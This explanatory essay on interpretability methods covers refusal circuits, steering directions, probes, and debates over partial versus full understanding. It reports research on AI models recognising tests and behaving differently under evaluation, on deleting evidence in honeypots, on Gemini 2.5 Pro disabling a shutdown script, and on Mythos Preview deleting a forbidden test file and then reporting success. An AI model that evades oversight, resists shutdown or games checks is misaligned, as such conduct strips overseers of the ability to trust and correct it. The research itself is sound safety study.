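Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed, but it will write one for either alone. It therefore has to infer the danger from the combination. Contrast sets built from openly harmful requests don't test for this kind of inference.

Lindsey and colleagues traced this refusal back from the "I" that begins Haiku's apology. To find connections that hold across prompts, they then followed the replacement model's weights into and out of a general "harmful request" feature. The features that feed into it often represent particular kinds of harm, and they are active in ordinary text as well as in chats. The features it feeds into promote refusal. On 200 varied harmful prompts, several dozen features consistently influenced refusals, which fell into loose groups. Lindsey and colleagues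 conclude that the mechanism is more complicated than a single linear yes-or-no classifier.

They suggest that pretraining teaches a model about many separate kinds of harm, and that fine-tuning connects them to general features for harmful requests. As evidence, they report that replacements trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features. But such text probably contains few refusals by a chat assistant, so the shortage may reflect the training text more than the model.

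The result fits the earlier evidence that several signals feed into a common decision to refuse. It also adds an order, from particular harms to a general assessment to refusal. But the weights belong to the replacement, and following them doesn't show which connections the original model uses on a given prompt.

### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. They say that even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

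Circuit traces can be incomplete partly because of error terms, which influence other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a trace ends when it reaches one. In Haiku, the average reconstruction error was 21.7%. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malicious software in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but they couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms.

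The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to particular tokens. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes this answer, but not why the model attends to it. The same happens with multiple-choice questions. Asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku picks option B, and the graph traces this to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers had to investigate by hand to find three features that seem to mark the correct answer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that older methods could explain the "Sally" case. Those methods also explained most of how GPT-2 small directs its attention to "Mary".

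The graphs contain only active features, so by default they omit features the model has suppressed. In the question about Jordan, the "can't answer" features mattered because they were weak or inactive. Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, which is similar to how one builds a direction.

A graph small enough to read also explains less. The table shows four versions of the graph for a prompt that asks for an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes in the graph. Error terms and pruned nodes both lower it.

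| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Anthropic estimates that it takes a few hours to understand the circuit for a prompt of only tens of words. Much of this time goes into labelling and grouping features. For example, when Ameisen and colleagues chose twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all of them, so someone has to group several features by hand to represent "say 'during'". Labels can also be wrong. The researchers at first thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They could correct this by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but they couldn't check a label about refusals in the same way, because there is no complete list of refusals.

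The replacement model may also reach the right output by different steps from the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged considerably over further layers. Self-repair, in which other components take over when one is disabled, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small, makes these checks harder. Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns fixed during their interventions, so their experiments can't show how the model would redirect its attention in response.

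Researchers have automated parts of this work. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) treats the search for a circuit as an optimisation problem, because earlier automated methods relied on inefficient searches or inaccurate approximations. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) criticises existing methods for treating a component as equally relevant at every token, and lets its role vary from token to token. This is useful in cases like the rhyming example, where the plan mattered at only one token. Anthropic has released software for drawing attribution graphs, and researchers from five organisations have used Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, to publish replications and extensions. These tools make it quicker to produce a graph, but people still have to decide what its nodes mean.

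### Tracing what writes and reads a direction

Researchers don't have to choose between a direction and a circuit. They can find a direction first, then look for the components that write it and read it. The residual stream makes the first step easy because it is a sum. If x₀ is the token's initial vector, the h's are the outputs of earlier attention heads and the m's are the outputs of earlier MLPs, then

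v·x = v·x₀ + Σ v·hᵢ + Σ v·mⱼ

Each term is one component's contribution to the projection onto the direction v. If the projection is 4 and one head contributes 3, that head is the obvious one to examine next. If a later neuron has input weights r, adding a·v to the activations changes its input by a·(r·v), ignoring the model's rescaling of activations. A neuron with a large r·v may therefore use the direction.

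Dot products between weights only show which connections are possible. Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature that promotes the names of games and found that many of its strongest connections were to unrelated features. Millions of features share the residual stream, so some overlap by accident, and a connection between two features that are never active together has no effect. The researchers therefore gave more weight to connections between features that are often active at the same time, which made the list of connections much easier to interpret. But a feature that reliably switches another off is rarely active alongside it, so this method could miss suppressive connections, such as those that switch off the "can't answer" feature.

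Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, used a similar approach to find neurons in MLPs. They start with two sets of possible first tokens, such as "No" and "Yes", and subtract the average output vector of one set from that of the other. This gives a direction v. They then run the model on two versions of a prompt and score each neuron by

(v·w) × (change in the neuron's activation)

where w is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream for each unit of activation. A high score means that the neuron responds to the difference between the prompts and writes along the direction. Finally, they remove the highest-scoring neurons to see whether the behaviour changes.

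Liu and colleagues reduced sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B by removing 20 neurons. The model had given up a correct answer in 11 of 30 conversations when the user challenged it, and did so in none after the removal. But removing ten of these neurons also stopped the model from correcting false claims in the user's first message. On 200 prompts containing such claims, the correction rate fell from 51.5% to zero. Doubling the ten neurons' output instead raised it to 88%.

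Liu and colleagues infer that the neurons make the model doubt the statement it is considering, whether the user's or its own, which helps if the user is wrong and does harm if the model's own answer was right. A researcher who built a contrast set only from challenged answers would probably label the resulting direction "sycophancy" and would not learn that the same neurons also produce useful corrections. However, the finding depended on testing both situations, and researchers could have tested a sycophancy direction the same way.

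### Removing neurons or adding a direction

Liu and colleagues could switch a model's replies from English to Chinese by adding a direction, but not by removing neurons. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the 50 highest-scoring neurons were all in the last four layers. Removing these, or as many as 200, did not change the language of the replies. They then took the direction from the output vectors of common English words to those of common Chinese characters, and added it at the last token each time the model generated a new one. Adding it at layer 20 made the model answer 99.1% of 580 English prompts in fluent Chinese. Qwen2.5-3B gave almost the same result.

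However, the direction worked in only three of the 19 models they tested.

| Family | Models tested | Fluent Chinese | Damaged text | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 13 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Llama | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemma | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

One sentence in the paper's appendix says that language is steerable in Llama too, but these results contradict it.

Liu and colleagues propose that adding a direction works only if the model's training was bilingual, the behaviour is linear, and the ratio of the last MLP's influence along the direction to that of the residual stream entering that layer is between 0.3 and 1.1. They derived these conditions from the same 19 models, and Qwen3.5-2B fails even though it is bilingual and within the range. The ratio is also doubtful because they list Qwen3-4B at 0.57, its value for refusal, but give its value for language as 0.20, which is outside the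 range.

Srivastav had switched Qwen3.5-2B's replies to Chinese with a direction computed from activations, so this failure is poor evidence that the model has no direction for language. Liu and colleagues may have used the wrong vector or the wrong strength. Their vector comes from the model's output weights, and the tool-choice experiments showed that such a vector can be much less effective in the middle layers than one computed from activations. The same might be true of the Llama models.

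A circuit may still determine the language of the answer, even though removing neurons didn't change it. Those neurons were in the last four layers, where the language is probably already settled, so they may respond to the choice without making it. Liu and colleagues think that attention determines the language, but they didn't trace the heads involved. In Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found features in the first few layers that detect the language of the prompt. Replacing them with another language's features changed the language of the answer while preserving its meaning. They also found that features for shared meanings often connect more strongly to English words than to their equivalents in other languages. That would help explain why English acts as a default, as Srivastav had proposed for a different model.

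The comparison shows that a direction can control a behaviour even when removing the most obvious neurons doesn't. It provides less evidence about circuits in general, because choosing MLP neurons by one method is only a small part of circuit analysis.

### Does a direction explain anything by itself?

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason to think that a direction can help explain a model's behaviour, rather than only mark where an explanation should go. Philosophers of science usually describe a mechanism as a set of parts and activities that are organised to produce something together. Mechanisms can be nested. For example, a neuron's firing is one step in how a brain works, and ion channels explain the firing. Neither level is more real than the other, and which one matters more depends on what researchers want to know.

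If so, researchers aren't making a mistake just by working at a higher level. But a single direction is only one part of a mechanism. "The refusal direction is active" leaves out what activates the direction and what follows from it. An explanation that included those parts, such as "the model assesses harm, which raises the refusal direction, which leads to an apology", would describe a mechanism in outline. Williams and colleagues mention philosophers who accept causal explanations without mechanisms. On that view, showing that changing the direction changes the behaviour could be enough.

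We can test whether a direction explains a behaviour by itself by keeping the projection fixed and changing everything else in the activation. If the behaviour stays the same, how the model arrived at that projection doesn't matter for this behaviour. For example, a request for a weapon and a request with missing information might both have a projection of 3. If the model refuses both equally often, the projection may well explain whether it refuses, but it doesn't explain how it refuses if the model gives a warning in one case and asks for details in the other.

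Most of the directions discussed so far would probably only partly pass this test. In the tool-choice experiments, for example, the rest of the activation also affected which tool the model chose.

Explaining behaviour with a direction also risks circularity. Researchers define the refusal direction by comparing refused requests with answered ones, so "the model refused because its refusal direction was active" can sound like the would-be doctor in Molière's play who says opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The explanation is still useful because it lets researchers predict what will happen when someone adds or removes the direction on new prompts. But it doesn't explain why an advertisement for two cleaning products should activate the direction.

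Circuit explanations are also incomplete. Each feature in an attribution graph reads and writes directions, and its label is a guess based on example texts. The graph doesn't explain the error terms or the attention patterns, which are held fixed. But it does add hypotheses about how one node affects the next, which researchers can test by changing the first and measuring the second.

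## For which purposes is a direction enough?

Directions and circuits both leave a lot unexplained, so researchers have to decide how much understanding a given job needs. Two posts from December 2025 give different answers. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now uses whatever methods work on a particular safety problem. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by Leo Gao of OpenAI, argues that the field should keep trying to understand networks fully.

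The two sides work closely together. Nanda, of the DeepMind team, commented on a draft of Gao's post, and researchers from DeepMind and Anthropic helped write *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

### The case for partial understanding

The DeepMind team was disappointed by everyone's progress towards complete reverse-engineering, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still leave large errors when they rebuild activations, and self-repair makes interventions hard to interpret. Models now also use tools and long chains of reasoning, which makes the computation behind one action much longer. The team thinks networks contain some clear structure and a long tail of messy rules, and that interpretability has succeeded only with the clear structure.

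Google DeepMind recommends measuring progress with proxy tasks, where success on today's models would be evidence of progress towards a larger goal. For example, researchers can train a hidden goal into a model and ask colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. Another proxy task is to predict the effect of changing a model, for example that removing the refusal direction will make it comply with harmful requests.

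The team learned this from its own work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 making them rebuild activations more accurately with fewer directions, but couldn't tell what a smaller error was useful for. Proxy tasks were more informative. The team had expected a classifier built from a few of an autoencoder's directions to generalise better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. The team concluded that sparse autoencoders are useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, but that someone who already knows what to look for should build a dataset for it. It also advises trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing and steering.

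*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this standard favours interventions over understanding. Interpretability research takes more resources than methods that look only at a model's text, and if both are judged by how much they improve the same score, the projects that continue may not be the ones that explained the most. A commenter under DeepMind's post adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. DeepMind's team concedes that undirected research might produce the largest breakthroughs, but expects researchers to do plenty of it anyway because they enjoy it.

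### The case for full understanding

Gao compares partial methods to repairing software by changing settings until it works. Someone who doesn't know why a repair works can't tell when it will stop working. Future models will probably differ a lot from current ones, so he wants knowledge that will still apply to them, or that at least gives some warning before a safety method fails. He also compares full understanding to a debugger, which shows a programmer many wrong assumptions at once, whereas each experiment rules out only a few.

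Gao thinks ambitious research can measure its progress too. One test is to replace everything outside a proposed circuit and see whether the model still performs as well. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of such tests, so researchers use weaker ones. He still reports large improvements. The circuit for completing "John gave a drink to" contains 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. His team has explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it did so in small models it had trained from scratch to have few connections, which are much easier to explain than an existing chat model.

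A commenter under Gao's post doubts that the goal is achievable. They argue that answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model could change the answer. The commenter sees little difference between settling for answers that are more reliable but not certain and taking the pragmatic approach.

Gao makes a good case that full understanding would be valuable, but in practice researchers usually have to choose between two partial explanations, a direction and an incomplete circuit. The case is weaker for the circuits they can trace today, because an attribution graph with large error terms can also fail without warning on a new model.

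### Steering a model away from recognising tests

DeepMind's main example comes from the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's report on that model. Anthropic's safety tests include honeypots, invented scenarios in which a model could do something unethical and apparently get away with it. In one, the model receives information that a compliance check is about to uncover its misconduct and that it could delete the evidence without leaving a record.

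Sonnet 4.5 did nothing unethical in 100 such scenarios, but it said in more than 80% of them that it might be in a test. Anthropic therefore wanted to know how it would behave if it recognised tests less often. The researchers collected 14 vectors that might represent this recognition:

- Four were sparse autoencoder features that had become more active on safety tests during training. One was for fake or suspicious content.
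- Six were other features from the sparse autoencoder, such as one for living in a simulation.
- Four were differences between the activations on single pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

They then subtracted each vector at every token while the model worked through the tests.

| Test | Said it might be a test, without steering | Misbehaviour without steering | Highest misbehaviour with steering | Misbehaviour of the older Claude Sonnet 4 |
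|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

In the honeypots, all 14 vectors made the model mention tests much less often. Ten random dictionary features had a smaller effect on these mentions and caused no misbehaviour.

DeepMind reports in its summary that steering revealed misbehaviour at a rate of roughly 8%, but this is accurate only for the most effective vectors on one of the three tests. Most of the other vectors produced misbehaviour rates between 1% and 5%, or no misbehaviour at all. With 100 scenarios, a measured rate of 8% is also compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 15%.

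DeepMind also states that the best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and that sparse autoencoders did not beat it. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because Anthropic gave all the sparse-autoencoder features the same length but scaled the prompt vectors by a different rule. In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, one prompt vector and one sparse-autoencoder feature stood out for causing several kinds of bad behaviour. The results still support DeepMind's more general point that a large investment in sparse autoencoders brought no clear advantage here.

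### Less recognition or weaker ethics?

Steering may have revealed how Sonnet 4.5 would behave outside a test, or caused misbehaviour that would never otherwise occur. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation measures recognition of a test, the second measures concern for ethics, and the activation is (2, 2). Subtracting 2 × (1, 0) removes only the recognition and leaves (0, 2). But if the researchers' vector is a mixture, (0.5, 0.5), subtracting 4 times that vector leaves (0, 0), which removes the concern for ethics as well. In both cases the model stops mentioning tests. If it then misbehaves, the researchers can't tell from the result alone which vector they subtracted.

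Anthropic considers a mixture unlikely but can't rule it out. The prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour, and the texts that activate the dictionary features don't seem to be about ethics. The random features are weaker evidence, because a random direction would rarely overlap much with one for ethics. The test on financial crimes gives some further support, because vectors that made the model less ethical might have caused misbehaviour there too, even though the model seldom mentioned being tested. But those scenarios may just be easier to resist.

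Steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In the compliance-check scenario, the steered model did its routine work and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Unsteered models usually reason aloud before they misbehave in such tests.

Choosing a vector by how much misbehaviour it causes would make the problem worse, because it favours vectors that contain some misbehaviour themselves. DeepMind advises choosing the vector by how well it suppresses recognition, and measuring misbehaviour only afterwards.

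Anthropic also checked whether the model ordinarily uses these representations. The researchers sampled ten replies to each honeypot from an earlier version of the model and measured the four features that had grown during training. Among replies that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. This suggests they play a small part in the model's normal behaviour. The features could still be a mixture, because a feature that partly represented ethics would also predict good behaviour.

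A cleaner test would use a model whose behaviour outside evaluations is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently when they are being evaluated. Researchers can then check whether steering brings back the behaviour they trained the model to show outside evaluations.

### Later results with the same method

Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models with better controls. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it replaced the random features with differences between pairs of harmless sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. It set the steering strength to about a tenth of the average length of an activation, roughly the highest strength that didn't make the model produce odd text.

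Only one of the four vectors for test recognition had a sizeable effect. It made Opus 4.6 more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from a system prompt. Misbehaviour stayed near zero in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, but this is weak evidence of how Opus 4.6 would act if it thought the situation was real. Anthropic used an activation oracle, a model that describes activations in words, to look for recognition that Opus 4.6 didn't mention. In the blackmail test, steering reduced this recognition but left a good deal of it.

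Anthropic offers another explanation for the increase in misuse. Checking whether a request is a test may be one way the model detects misuse, including in real use. If so, suppressing test recognition removes a useful safeguard, and the steered model is a poor guide to how the model behaves in real use, even if the vector represents only test recognition.

The results were similar for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026. Three new vectors all increased misbehaviour moderately, mainly cooperation with misuse. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6.

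Newer models make the problem more pressing. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that it seems largely possible to distinguish tests from real use using Claude Sonnet 5's activations, though the effects on its behaviour have been modest so far. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5 often recognised tests and didn't always mention it. An outside review, *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, argues that Anthropic underestimates how often this happens.

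### Detecting a known behaviour

A probe is good enough for detection if it is accurate on the conversations it will monitor, even if it doesn't measure the cause of the behaviour.

Probes are attractive mainly because they require little computation. In Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe performs 8,192 multiplications, one for each entry of an activation, while the model performs roughly 70 billion for each token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini (2026)* explains that probes reuse activations the model has already computed, so no second language model has to read the whole text. Researchers have also tried more complex probes, such as ones that use attention to combine information from different tokens.

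Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a company ran the deception probe for Llama 3.3 70B, which has a false-alarm rate of 1%, on a million conversations, 100 of them deceptive. Even if the probe caught all 100, it would also flag about 10,000 honest conversations, so only about one flag in 100 would be correct. The company could still save a lot of money by having a larger model read only the flagged conversations.

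A probe also has to do better than simpler signals. *Detection Without Correction (2026)* compared probes for made-up answers with output confidence, which is based on the probabilities the model gives to its own words. In models with more than 410 million weights, confidence detected made-up answers at least as well as the probes did. The probes' advantage was that they could flag a likely made-up answer before the model had written anything, so the model could, for example, be made to look up sources first. Here too, detecting the problem wasn't enough to control it, since steering failed to correct the answers in all seven models tested.

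Developers who train a model to avoid setting off a probe may teach it to hide the signal instead of changing its behaviour. A commenter under Gao's post expects circuits to be harder to fool in this way, but this has not been shown. A detector based on a circuit should have to raise at least as many correct alarms as a probe on the same conversations, at an acceptable cost.

### Shifting a behaviour

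To change a behaviour with a direction, researchers need evidence that the change is reliable on individual prompts and doesn't damage anything else they care about. They should also compare steering with prompting and fine-tuning, which often work better. DeepMind's team thinks suppressing test recognition is an exception. Capable models can often detect invented scenarios and text written by other models, so tests that pass for real situations are hard to write.

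Controlling a model requires less understanding than the other purposes. DeepMind describes the work on Sonnet 4.5 as a use of model internals but not as interpretability, because its main purpose was to control the model. An intervention that works can be enough for an engineer even if it explains very little. Edits to a circuit also have to be judged by their results, since knowing which neurons made Qwen3.5-2B sycophantic did not prevent side effects.

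### Diagnosing a cause

Diagnosing a behaviour requires evidence that distinguishes between its possible causes, because different causes need different remedies. Sonnet 4.5 might behave better in tests because it is trying to pass them, in which case good test results are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Anthropic points out that recognising a test might instead remind the model of its ethical principles. Developers might then be able to improve its behaviour in real use by adding a reminder to the prompt.

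DeepMind's post describes Sonnet 4.5 as deliberately choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. The steering results don't establish this, since they are also compatible with a reminder. Anthropic says it doesn't yet understand the mechanism and suggests that circuit-finding methods might help.

A circuit helped explain a strange error in Opus 4.6. During training, the model calculated that the area of a triangle was 24 but kept answering 48, while also writing that it was doing so by accident. Anthropic used an attribution graph to trace the 48 back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model processed the problem. This suggested that the model had memorised the wrong answer. The training data supported this diagnosis, because an error in the answer key had rewarded the model for answering 48. A direction for "48" could have shown that the model was inclined to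 write this number, but not that the inclination started with the problem statement rather than the calculation.

Sometimes researchers need neither a direction nor a circuit to explain a model's behaviour. Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied. This test was convincing because the diagnosis predicted which change would work, and explanations based on directions or circuits can be tested in the same way.

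### Discovering unknown behaviour

A difference in means can only test a hypothesis that researchers already have, so sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs are better suited to discovery. For example, researchers found the features for fake and fictional content in Sonnet 4.5 by comparing two stages of training without looking for any particular concept.

These methods can still miss things. In one training task, Mythos Preview deleted a test file although its instructions forbade changing test files, and then reported success. Anthropic used an activation verbaliser, which, like the oracle for Opus 4.6, describes activations in words. The descriptions often mentioned how a grader would judge the deletion, which didn't come up in the model's written reasoning. The sparse autoencoder had features for breaking rules but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic suspects that the autoencoder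 was too small to learn one.

However, a verbaliser can make things up, and it is hard to check a description of something the model never wrote. A difference-in-means probe for recognising tests agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. Anthropic was more confident about the conversations both methods flagged, but it didn't test whether the apparent thoughts about a grader influenced what the model did.

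The best evidence for a discovery method is that it can find something other people have hidden. In the hidden-goal experiment that DeepMind recommends, researchers found the goal without being told what it was. DeepMind's team warns that the task was easier than it sounds, because the researchers had access to a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents. In some cases, a good search engine might have been enough.

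### Guaranteeing absence

Guaranteeing that a model will never deceive anyone needs much stronger evidence than the other purposes. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 independent trials, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. This calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is doubtful if the model recognises tests. A probe that never raises an alarm has the same limitation, and it may also be measuring the wrong thing, since a model could deceive people without having a direction for deception.

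The case for ambitious research is strongest when the purpose is to be sure that an AI honestly reports its beliefs. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* suggests that full understanding might one day make this possible, and asks what pragmatic research could offer instead. DeepMind's post doesn't propose a way to obtain such a guarantee. Current circuits can't provide one either, because each attribution graph covers a single prompt, and an unexplained error term could contain what researchers are looking for.

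*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* gives a reason not to dismiss the goal. Programmers verify important software, including versions of the Linux kernel, even though nobody can prove much about how an arbitrary program will behave on new inputs. They understand the code they verify, and have often written it to make verification easier. Gao applies a similar idea to neural networks with his sparse models, but the most he hopes for in the near term is an interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018.
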